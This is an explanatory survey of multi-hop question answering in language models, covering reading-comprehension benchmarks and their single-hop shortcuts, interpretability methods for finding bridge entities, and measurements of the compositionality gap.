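# Multi-hop question answering in language models: can they chain facts internally?

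## What a chained question demands of a language model

Multi-hop question answering means answering a question that requires more than one fact, where the result of one look-up is the subject of the next. Researchers first gave such questions to language models, which are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text, to test reading. They later used them to test whether a model can combine facts it has stored. The results of these later tests are harder to interpret, because a model can give the right answer without chaining any facts.

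A person asked "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" would recall that John Lennon performed the song, and then that Lennon's wife was Yoko Ono. Each look-up is a hop. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) gives this example as a sentence for the model to complete, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and writes each fact as a triple of an entity, a relation and another entity. The first fact is (e1, r1, e2), or (Imagine, performer, John Lennon). The second is (e2, r2, e3), or (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). Each triple by itself is an atomic fact. The two-hop question names e1 and both relations and asks for e3, but leaves out e2, the bridge entity, which the model has to supply.

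Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, treat each relation as a function, so that r1(e1) = e2 and the whole question becomes r2(r1(e1)). A function has only one value, but a relation such as "spouse" can have several answers, as it does for John Lennon, who married twice. Yang and colleagues therefore keep only facts whose answer is either the only one or the best known.

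### Three settings

The same question can test quite different abilities, depending on where the facts are and on what the model may write before it answers.

In reading tests, the facts are in documents that come with the question. *ATTUNER* (2026), a paper on reusing a model's stored computations, has an example similar to the one above: "Who is the spouse of the Green performer?" One document identifies Steve Hillage as the performer of Green, and another names Miquette Giraudy as his partner. The model must find and link the two passages, but it doesn't need to have learned either fact beforehand.

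Other tests supply no documents, so the model has to rely on parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its weights during training, though it may write at any length before answering. It can write that John Lennon performed "Imagine", then use that sentence to work out who Lennon's wife was. These written intermediate steps are called a chain of thought, and they turn a two-hop question into two successive one-hop questions. Practical systems often combine written steps with documents. In a transcript from *A²TGPO* (2026), which trains models to search, a model has to name the spouse of the actor who plays Vision in *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. It first writes that it needs to identify the actor, then runs a search, which returns Paul Bettany.

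The strictest tests also rely on parametric knowledge but require the answer at once. Any chaining must then happen inside the network, which is called latent composition. Letting a model write out its steps can make a large difference. On a two-step factual task from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), accuracy was 19.57% for direct answers and 35.71% with a chain of thought. However, a low score on direct answers is ambiguous, because the model may lack one of the facts. The usual measure is therefore the compositionality gap, which is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those for which it answers both single-hop questions correctly.

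### One forward pass

Nearly all these models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, each vector has 1,600 entries and passes through 48 layers. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to next token.

The vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, in two steps. If h(l) stands for the streams after layer l, then

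h′(l) = h(l−1) + Attention(h(l−1))

h(l) = h′(l) + FeedForward(h′(l))

Attention moves information between positions, and in these models a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The feed-forward step works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes attention mainly as routing and feed-forward layers as a frequent site of factual recall. Feed-forward layers suit recall because of their form, which *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) writes, leaving out constant terms, as f(x·Kᵀ)·V. The layer compares the input x with a set of stored keys K, and each key that matches adds its stored value from V to the stream. A key that responds to "Imagine" could add information about Lennon.

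Researchers know in some detail how a model recalls a single fact, at least for older models. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) took about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", all of which the model completed correctly. They then blocked attention from the last token to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time, and measured the change in the answer's probability. Blocking attention to the relation words reduced that probability by 35 to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced it by up to 60%, with the effect appearing at later layers. These results, together with further tests, suggested that recall happens in three steps. First, early feed-forward layers add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at the subject's last token. Then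 information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the matching attribute, "Apple", from the subject's vector.

A single hop therefore takes up a good part of the model's layers, and a second hop has to start from the result of the first. Suppose a 48-layer model identifies John Lennon at layer 30, but the feed-forward layers that hold facts about Lennon are among the first 20. Those layers have already run, and within a forward pass nothing travels from a later layer back to an earlier one, except in looped transformers, which run the same layers more than once. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that in the standard design, the chain of thought is the only way to carry a result back to earlier layers. Once the model has written "John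 Lennon", those tokens enter at the first layer and all 48 layers are available again.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also quantify this limit using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through something readable, such as a written token. For a transformer with L layers, vectors of width D and a text of T tokens, this depth grows at most in proportion to L(log T + log D). They calculate an upper bound of 11,662 steps for Google's Gemma 3 27B at its maximum text length. Each step is an elementary operation such as an addition or a multiplication, so the figure does not convert into a number of hops.

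Complexity theory gives a similar picture. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 result that a circuit whose depth stays constant, however long the input is, can reproduce a single forward pass. Written steps lift this restriction. According to a survey, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a constant-depth transformer that writes T steps can simulate any Boolean circuit of size T. These theorems concern computations that get longer as the input grows, so they don't rule out answering a two-hop question in one pass, since a deep enough network has room for both look-ups. It remains open whether models learn to do both in training, and in particular whether the second fact is available at the layers where the model needs it.

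### Ways to a right answer

A model that completes the sentence with "Yoko Ono" may have composed the two facts, or it may have taken a shortcut, a route that skips the bridge entity. One shortcut is a stored association between e1 and e3. Many texts mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together, so a model could learn the pair without using any facts about Lennon. Another shortcut is to guess from frequency. Yoko Ono is one of the most famous spouses of performers, so her name is a reasonable guess whatever the song.

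Biran and colleagues screen for both shortcuts by deleting words from the question. If the model still answers "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is", it is probably guessing a popular name. If it does so for "The spouse of Imagine is", it probably links the song directly to the answer. The screen is useful but can err either way. A model might fail it despite composing the facts properly, because it took "the spouse of Imagine" to mean the performer's spouse, and a model that had memorised the whole question would pass.

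The difference between the routes is clearer when someone changes a fact or introduces a new one. For example, someone might edit the model's weights so that it names David Bowie as the performer of "Imagine", or train it on one sentence about a newly released song by a singer whose husband it can already name.

| Route | The performer of "Imagine" becomes David Bowie | A new song by a known singer |
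|---|---|---|
| Composition | The answer changes to Bowie's wife, Iman | Correct at once |
| Stored e1-to-e3 association | Still Yoko Ono | No answer, because no text has paired the song with the husband |
| Guess from frequency | Still Yoko Ono | Correct only if the husband happens to be the popular guess |

Developers sometimes correct a model by editing single facts. Yang and colleagues observe that if a model recalls chained answers ready-made, editing the base facts will never be enough, because the change cannot spread to those answers. However, an edit's failure to spread does not necessarily mean that the chained answer was stored separately. The edit may have altered only how the model completes one particular phrasing. Yang and colleagues also expect a model's prediction to draw on several pathways at once, from shallow word co-occurrence to real multi-hop reasoning, so the question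 for any one answer may be how much each pathway contributed.

### Tools for looking inside

Behaviour alone doesn't fully distinguish these routes, so researchers have looked for the bridge entity in the residual stream. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). At the end of a forward pass, the model multiplies the last layer's vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, applies it to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The words "spider" and "legs" appear among the top-scoring tokens after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

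That looks like the model chaining facts internally, and the logit lens takes very little compute. But the method assumes that middle layers encode information in the same format as the last one, which is often false in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no interpretable output for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The logit lens also yields single tokens, so a name like John Lennon appears only in pieces.

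Patchscopes avoids some of this by having a model describe the vector in words. Ghandeharioun and colleagues copy a vector from one forward pass into another, whose prompt is designed to elicit a description. For entities, the prompt lists a few names (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung), each with a one-line explanation, followed by a placeholder "x". The experimenter overwrites the vector at "x" and lets the model continue. If it writes that John Lennon was an English musician, the vector carried enough information for the model to produce that description. Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the layers after the insertion can also contribute information. This matters for two-hop questions because a vector that held only the unresolved description "performer of Imagine" might be resolved to John Lennon during the second run.

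Both tools only read a model's internal vectors, whereas activation patching changes them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the method in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves its internal vectors, then runs the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one vector with its saved counterpart. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, that vector matters to the answer. Repeating this for each layer and position shows where the landmark makes a difference.

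What copying a vector tests also depends on the direction. Copying one from a run that gives the right answer into one that fails tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying from a failing run into a working one tests whether the original vector was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

To test composition on a chained question, an experiment has to change the bridge entity and leave the rest of the vector alone. Replacing the whole vector at "Imagine" with the one from a run on "Space Oddity", which Bowie performed, could change the answer from Yoko Ono to Iman. But the whole vector carries everything the model has gathered about the song, including any direct association between "Space Oddity" and Iman, so the new answer wouldn't show that the model had chained the two facts.

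### When the bridge entity is present but idle

Even if one of the reading tools finds John Lennon in a middle layer, the model may not have used Lennon to reach its answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a toy network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and has three hidden units. The first holds i + j, the second holds i + j + k, and the third holds k. The output copies the second unit. The sum i + j looks like a natural intermediate step, and anyone can read it perfectly from the first unit, but that unit has no connection to the output, so changing its value would have no effect.

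In the experiments of Geva and colleagues, the vector for a subject came to encode many related words. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's vector encoded Marvel, Ultron, Tony and Stark. By the same process, the vector for "Imagine" may well encode Lennon whether the question is about his wife or about the year the song came out.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) gives the clearest demonstration in a large model. The experimenters gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named its language, and used a refined version of the logit lens to read the word "Spanish" in the model's middle layers. They then replaced the component for Spanish with the one for French. Asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model now answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still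 wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the word was about equally readable in both tasks, but only naming an author depended on it. The continuation plainly relied on some other representation of the language that the swap left untouched.

A classifier can also miss information that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found middle-layer vectors that changed the model's count when patched, although classifiers trained to read the count from them recovered little. A failure to find Lennon is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped him. A small effect from an intervention can mislead too, because networks sometimes contain backup components that take over when another part is disrupted. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the part under test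 looked much less important than it was.

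## 2018–2022: Multi-hop reading benchmarks and the questions that needed only one hop

The first large tests of multi-hop question answering gave the model documents to read, and their designers took a correct answer as a sign that it had linked two of them. In 2019 three research groups found that a model could often get the answer from one document alone. Later datasets removed many of these shortcuts, but not all.

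### The first datasets

Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, built the WikiHop dataset from Wikipedia and Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples. They made each query by removing the last entity from a triple, such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, India), and kept it only if the Wikipedia article on the first entity didn't state the answer. From that article they followed links to others, up to three documents in a chain, and collected the right answer along with other entities of the same type. The model has to choose among these options. In this example, the article on the gardens gives their location as Mumbai, and the article on Mumbai places the city in India. The gardens also overlook the Arabian Sea, whose article mentions Pakistan, Iran and Somalia, so these became wrong options.

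A companion dataset, MedHop, applies the same method to drug interactions, with research abstracts as documents. In one query, the task is to identify a drug that interacts with leuprolide. The answer is triptorelin, because both drugs are connected to the same protein. No single abstract mentions the two drugs together.

Welbl and colleagues found that the answers in WikiHop, their automatically built dataset, could often be guessed from which documents came with the query. If the article on London was among them, the answer was usually the United Kingdom, whatever the query. A rule that relied only on such pairings of document and answer scored 74.6%. They therefore discarded queries with frequent pairings, which cut the training set from about 528,000 queries to 44,000 and the rule's score to 36.7%. MedHop was too small to filter this way. On its standard version, the most successful method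 was to choose the drug that had most often been the right answer in training. To remove such cues, Welbl and colleagues also made versions of both datasets with placeholders instead of names.

Even after the filtering, annotators found that 44.1% of WikiHop queries needed only one document, counting only queries whose answers followed or probably followed from the text. For example, one query asks for a footballer's country of citizenship, and the first document describes him as Polish.

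In *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, Talmor and Berant (2018) started from 4,737 simple questions, each with a formal query to the Freebase database. They extended the queries automatically and paid crowd workers to reword the resulting questions in natural English. About 45% of the questions in the resulting dataset, ComplexWebQuestions, chain facts, as in "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" Another 45% ask for something that meets two conditions. The model has to search the web for evidence. Talmor and Berant's system scored 27.5 when it split each question into simpler ones and searched for each separately, and 20.8 when it didn't.

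Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers write the questions for *HotpotQA*, which became a standard test, from scratch. They showed the workers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, one of which linked to the other, and asked for a "bridge" question that required both. For example, "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" needs one paragraph to identify the MVP, Buddy Hield, and another to find his team, the Sacramento Kings. About a quarter of the time, the workers instead saw two similar entities and wrote a comparison question, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. A comparison question requires two facts but has no hidden middle entity, since it names both entities being compared.

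The workers also marked the sentences they had relied on, called supporting facts, so a test can check whether a model finds the evidence as well as the answer. In the distractor setting, the model gets the two original paragraphs, called gold paragraphs, mixed with eight others that share words with the question. In the full-wiki setting, it has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, which number more than five million.

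HotpotQA answers are phrases copied from the text, or "yes" or "no". Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the right one. The more common measure, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's words that are in the right answer, and recall, the share of the right answer's words that the model gave. If the right answer is "Barack Obama", then "President Barack Obama" has an F1 of 0.8. Papers usually multiply F1 by 100.

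| Dataset | Questions | Material | Measure | Best early system | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiHop | 51,318 | About 14 documents and 20 options | Accuracy | 54.5% (names masked) | 74% |
| MedHop | 2,508 | About 36 abstracts and 9 options | Accuracy | 58.4% (most frequent answer) | – |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 34,689 | Web search | Share of top answers that are right | 27.5% | 63.0% |
| HotpotQA, distractor | 112,779 in both settings | 10 paragraphs | F1 | 59.0 | 91.4 |
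| HotpotQA, full-wiki | 112,779 in both settings | All opening paragraphs | F1 | 34.4 | – |

### Finding the evidence and combining it

A low score on these tests can mean that a model failed to find the right passages or that it failed to combine them. To try to separate the two, Welbl and colleagues gave BiDAF, a neural network for reading tests, only the documents on the path to the right answer. Its accuracy on the masked version of WikiHop rose from 54.5% to 81.2%, so much of the difficulty lay in choosing among documents. BiDAF may still not have chained facts, because removing the other documents also removed most of the plausible wrong answers.

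They also did the reverse, removing every document that mentioned none of the options. The removed documents usually included the start of the chain. Accuracy fell to 44.6%, which suggests that BiDAF had made some use of links between documents. But on the queries that annotators had confirmed as needing several documents, accuracy fell only about two points, from 59.8% to 57.7%.

In HotpotQA, finding the evidence is mainly a problem for bridge questions. When Yang, Qi and colleagues gave their model all of Wikipedia instead of ten paragraphs, its F1 fell from 59.1 to 30.4 on bridge questions but only from 55.1 to 50.7 on comparison questions. A comparison question usually names both articles it needs, whereas a bridge question leaves out the name of the middle entity, so a search for the question's words may never reach the second article.

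### A two-hop question with a one-hop answer

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) includes a HotpotQA question with all ten of its paragraphs. The question is what the animal protected by the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala used to be called. Readers are meant to answer it in two hops, learning from one paragraph that the Lomako Forest Reserve, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, protects the habitat of the bonobo, and from another that the bonobo was "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee".

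The other eight paragraphs are about places, including a former quarry in northern France, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana and several small Caribbean islands. The search picked them because they share words such as "réserve naturelle" with the question. Only the bonobo paragraph is about an animal. A reader can therefore copy the name after "formerly called" in that paragraph without doing the first hop, which is to find out which animal lives in the reserve.

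The weakness comes from the choice of paragraphs. If a model had to search all of Wikipedia, many animals would fit "former name of the animal", and it would need the reserve to identify the right one. In that setting, though, Min and colleagues' search failed to find the paragraph about the bonobo because the question does not name the ape.

To find out how common such questions were, Min and colleagues built a model that could not combine paragraphs. It used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to read each paragraph separately with the question. For each paragraph, it produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then gave the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. This model reached 67.1 F1 in the distractor setting, when the best result on the public leaderboard was 69.8.

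People could also often answer bridge questions when one of the two gold paragraphs was missing. Graduate students scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs, and a different group scored 82.1 without that gold paragraph.

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

- 27% needed both hops.
- 35% had distractors too weak to compete with the answer, as in the bonobo example.
- 26% contained a redundant condition. One asks which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures, but the company had only one founder.
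- 8% had only one hop to begin with.
- 4% had a wrong or ambiguous answer in the dataset.

Yang, Qi and colleagues had estimated that only about 6% of HotpotQA questions needed only one hop. The two estimates probably differ so much because Min and colleagues took the distractors into account and looked only at bridge questions. On comparison questions that required both facts, however, the single-paragraph model did little better than chance.

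Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence separately and only had to pick one that contained the answer. It succeeded on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions and 66.1% of WikiHop queries, compared with 5.4% and 6.5% for random choice. Picking a sentence is easier than giving the answer, so these figures somewhat overstate how many questions such a model could solve.

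Chen and Durrett also found a more serious problem with WikiHop. A model that saw the query and the options, but no documents, chose correctly 59.7% of the time, while three recent systems that read the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. In one example, the query asks for a person's employer and only one option is an organisation, so the answer can be guessed without reading. The multiple-choice format was largely the cause. When Chen and Durrett turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test, with nine random entities as wrong options, the model without documents scored 68.0%, only two points below a version of BiDAF that read the paragraphs.

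### Whether models took the shortcuts

These experiments showed that shortcuts existed, but a model that can combine two paragraphs might not use them. In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) tested whether models did by blocking the shortcuts and leaving the right answers in place. They had found shortcuts in 26 of 50 bridge questions. One of these was what award the IFFHS, a football statistics body, gave to goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. The answer is World's Best Goalkeeper, and a model can find it by looking for "IFFHS" and "1992", without identifying the father.

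Jiang and Bansal added an altered copy of the paragraph containing the answer, in which the IFFHS names someone else "World's Best Defender". The right answer stays the same, because this person is not Schmeichel's father. With the altered copy added, a standard reading model answered "World's Best Defender". Over the whole development set, its exact-match score fell from 42.3 to 26.7, and in 96% of the new errors the wrong answer included text from an added document. This is good evidence that the model had relied on matching words.

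Training on the altered documents brought the score back up to 37.7, but the model may not have learned to make both hops. In a similar experiment, Min and colleagues replaced the distractors with the ones that most misled their single-paragraph model, and its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Training on such distractors brought its F1 back up to 60.1, although the model still read only one paragraph at a time, so it had apparently learned new shortcuts.

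Jiang and Bansal also built a model with two explicit reading steps and trained it to locate the bridge entity after the first step. It did better than the standard model, but the added documents still reduced its score from 47.7 to 34.7.

### Measuring disconnected reasoning

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, estimated how much of a model's score could come from shortcuts of this kind. They used the term "disconnected reasoning" for cases where a model answers without connecting the two supporting facts, even if it uses both. One of their example questions asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. A model should find the year, 1947, and then look for a country that became independent that year. But if only one paragraph mentions a country's independence, the model can answer "India" without finding the year.

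Their test works on any model. The experimenter runs the model twice on the full set of paragraphs, removing a different one of the two supporting paragraphs each time, and keeps the answer with the higher confidence. Neither run includes both supporting paragraphs, so a correct answer can't have come from combining them. Subtracting the model's score on this test from its ordinary score leaves the part that depended on having both.

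XLNet, a large language model of the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but 17.5 of those points came from linking facts. A much simpler network from 2018 had a lower total score but gained about as many points this way. Nearly all the apparent progress in multi-hop reading had therefore come from finding answers without linking the facts. As a check, Trivedi and colleagues ran the test on a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time, and its score hardly changed, as expected.

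The 17.5 points are best read as a minimum, because XLNet may have combined the facts when it had both, even on questions it could answer without combining them.

A proposed stricter version of HotpotQA also shows the model copies of each question's paragraphs with one supporting fact missing. The model must recognise that these copies are insufficient to answer the question, and it gets no credit for its answer if it misjudges any of them. This lowered the highest score obtained through disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7 F1.

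### Building questions that need every hop

Other researchers made new datasets. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated 192,606 questions from templates and Wikidata triples, with ten paragraphs each. Their dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, has four types of question:

- Compositional questions chain two relations, as in "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?"
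- Inference questions hide the chain behind a single relation. "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?" requires finding the earl's father and then the father's father.
- Comparison questions work as in HotpotQA.
- Bridge-comparison questions combine both, for example by asking which of two films has the older director.

Each question comes with the triples that lead to its answer. For the compositional and inference questions, Ho and colleagues made sure the first paragraph mentioned the bridge entity but not the answer. Even so, a single-hop model solved 154,878 questions, about 80%. The researchers used those questions only for training and took the test questions from the rest. On the finished dataset, a single-hop model scored 8.7 F1 points lower than on HotpotQA.

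Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built the multi-hop questions in *MuSiQue* from existing single-hop ones. "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines "Who was the first President of Namibia?", whose answer is Sam Nujoma, with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?", whose answer is Hifikepunye Pohamba. Two questions can form a pair if the answer to the first is a named entity that appears in the second.

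Most such pairs would have the same weakness as the bonobo question, so they filtered them with trained reading models. They removed the linking name from the second question, leaving roughly "Who succeeded ___?", and gave it to a model with the right paragraph and nine distractors. If the model could still find Pohamba, they discarded the question. They also gave the first question to a model with no paragraphs, and discarded it if the model knew the answer anyway. If M is the model, C the paragraphs, q1 and q2 the two questions, and a1 and a2 their answers, a pair survives only when

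M(q2 without a1; C) ≠ a2 and M(q1; no paragraphs) ≠ a1

In practice the filters allowed for partly right answers. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed.

This strictness is needed because a shortcut can be more accurate than following the whole chain. Suppose a model answers any single-hop question correctly with probability p. If it goes through all k hops, it succeeds with probability at most pᵏ, which for p = 0.8 is 64% with two hops and 41% with four. Suppose it can also answer the last question alone, without the linking name, with probability r. Adding hops does not lower r, so following the whole chain can be more accurate than the shortcut only if r is smaller than pᵏ.

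Trivedi and colleagues then combined the surviving pairs into chains of two to four hops, and crowd workers wrote the final questions. Each of the 24,814 questions comes with 20 paragraphs. The distractors among them are evidence for other single-hop questions, so they look like plausible sources. No single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph from the training set appears in the test set.

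They compared the new dataset with its predecessors by training each model on about 20,000 questions from each dataset. The same crowd workers answered 125 questions from each dataset, so the human score for HotpotQA differs from the earlier score. All scores are F1.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
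| Model that sees the question but no paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Model that sees the paragraphs but no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Highest score through disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA the best model scored 79.8, 3.4 points below people. On MuSiQue the best model scored 49.8, 28.2 points below people. People also scored lower on MuSiQue, but the gap grew mainly because the models' scores fell much further. Trivedi and colleagues describe the MuSiQue gap as three times the gap on earlier datasets.

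The filters used transformers, which could have made the dataset hard for transformers in particular, so Trivedi and colleagues also tested an older recurrent network. It scored only 13.6. They also rebuilt the dataset without some of its safeguards. Without the filter for disconnected pairs, the single-paragraph model's score rose from 32.0 to 59.2. With an ordinary random split between training and test questions, it rose to 85.1, and a model that never saw the question scored 69.5. Facts repeated across training and test questions could thus give away answers as much as weak distractors could.

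MuSiQue only partly removed the problem. A model could still score 37.8 points through disconnected reasoning, about four-fifths of the 47.3 that the same type of model scored normally. The results by number of hops are also suspicious. A model that answered the sub-questions explicitly, one after another, scored 57.9 on two hops, 47.9 on three and 28.1 on four, roughly the decline that the calculation predicts. A model that answered directly scored about 42 at every number of hops, as one would expect if it often skipped to the last sub-question.

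A harder version pairs each question with a copy that lacks the evidence for one hop, and a model gets credit only if it tells the two apart. On this version, the single-paragraph model scored 2.3 and the best model scored 34.8.

### The same datasets in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use most of these datasets, now mainly to evaluate methods built around large language models. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) uses WikiHop, and *KGCaRe* (2026), which builds a graph of facts from the documents, uses 500 questions from HotpotQA. *ConRAG* (2026), a method for finding chains of relations in text, uses 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

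In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model answers MuSiQue's sub-questions in order, filling each answer into the next sub-question, before it returns to the original question. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes an agent that searches for evidence hop by hop and checks its answer before giving it. The agent rejects any answer that already appears in the question or is only the bridge entity. For the question about Namibia's president, it would reject "Sam Nujoma".

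Newer datasets use other sources and are often much smaller. According to a comparison in *DocHop-QA* (2025), NovelHopQA has about 3,800 model-written questions on books from Project Gutenberg, and FanOutQA has about 1,000 human-written questions on Wikipedia articles. DocHop-QA draws on about 20,000 pairs of scientific articles.

Scores on the older sets are also harder to interpret for current language models. Trivedi and colleagues warned in 2020 that their test would be unfair to a model that had already learned one of the facts. The model could correctly combine the missing fact from memory with the one in the text, and the test would still count this as disconnected reasoning. A language model trained on Wikipedia may have learned both facts, or the final answer, before it is given any of the paragraphs.

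## 2022–2023: Testing whether models can combine facts they already know

In 2022 and 2023, researchers turned to testing models on facts they could already recall, without giving them documents. Some measured how often a model that knew two facts still failed a two-hop question that required combining them. Others changed one of the facts stored in the model and checked whether the answers that depended on it changed too.

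### The compositionality gap

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Compositional Celebrities, a dataset of questions designed to combine two facts that are each common in training text but unlikely to appear there together. Each question joins a famous person's birthplace or birth year to a fact about that country or year. One question asks for the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace, and another asks who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born. Many texts say that Kahlo came from Mexico, and many give Mexico's calling code, but few would mention Kahlo and the code together.

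The dataset has about 8,600 questions of 17 types, written from templates. Most are about birthplaces. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024), which studies what happens inside models as they answer, uses 6,547 of its prompts, of 14 types, with 117 countries as bridge entities.

Press and colleagues also asked the two one-hop questions behind each two-hop question. Let B be the number of cases in which the model answers both one-hop questions correctly, and C the number of those in which it also answers the two-hop question correctly. Then

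compositionality gap = (B − C) / B

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested models on 20 hand-written chains, such as Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, correctly answered all 20 first-hop and all 20 second-hop questions but only 12 of the chained ones, so its gap was (20 − 12)/20, or 40%. With a different wording, it correctly answered 14 chained questions, which would make the gap 30%. The models typically erred by stopping at the bridge entity, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

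Press and colleagues found a gap of about 40% for the GPT-3 family, OpenAI's models of 2020 to 2022, and it did not shrink as the models grew. With the same gap, a larger model can still answer more two-hop questions just by knowing more facts. Suppose a small model knows both facts for 100 of 1,000 questions and answers 60 of the chained ones, while a large model knows both facts for 500 and answers 300. Two-hop accuracy rises from 6% to 30%, but both models fail on 40% of the questions for which they know both facts.

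Press and colleagues found that GPT-3's one-hop accuracy rose faster with model size than its two-hop accuracy. They argued that larger models memorise and recall more facts without a corresponding improvement in combining them. They inferred this from the accuracy trend and had no direct evidence of what the models did internally.

Accuracy also varied widely by type of question. GPT-3 correctly answered 84.6% of the questions about the internet domain of a person's birthplace, but only 1.2% of those about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in a person's birth year, although it correctly answered about 80% of the one-hop questions behind the latter. It answered about 81% of two-hop questions correctly when it gave the correct one-hop answers a probability close to 1, but only about 43% when those probabilities were lowest. The compositionality gap counts all correct one-hop answers equally,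 however low their probability, so part of the gap may reflect weak recall.

Later measurements only partly support the claim about scale. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) used short prompts with ten worked examples instead of full questions. It combined two factual tasks (from a park to its country's capital, and from a book to its author's birth year), one linguistic task and one arithmetic task. In Meta's Llama 3 models, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, but it did not improve between 70 billion and the 405-billion version trained to follow instructions. In the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% to 49%. The tasks differ too much from Compositional Celebrities to compare these results with the 40% figure, but size helped within each family, with diminishing returns.

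Even so, a model's knowledge of the separate facts was a poor predictor of whether it could combine them. Across 18 tasks, the share of examples in which the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 got every hop right did not correlate with the share in which it also got the composition right. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which fine-tuned models of all sizes tested recalled single facts almost perfectly but stayed at chance on two-hop questions about people kept out of the two-hop training. The paper attributes this to what the models saw in pretraining rather than to a lack of capacity.

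### Letting the model name the bridge entity

Compositional Celebrities is large but repetitive, so Press and colleagues also wrote Bamboogle, a small, varied dataset of 125 questions, by hand. According to *ParallelSearch* (2025), annotators read random Wikipedia articles and joined two unrelated facts about an article's topic. One question is who was the first African American mayor of the most populous city in the United States. *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (2023) notes that the questions had not appeared on the web before and that a Google search does not answer them directly.

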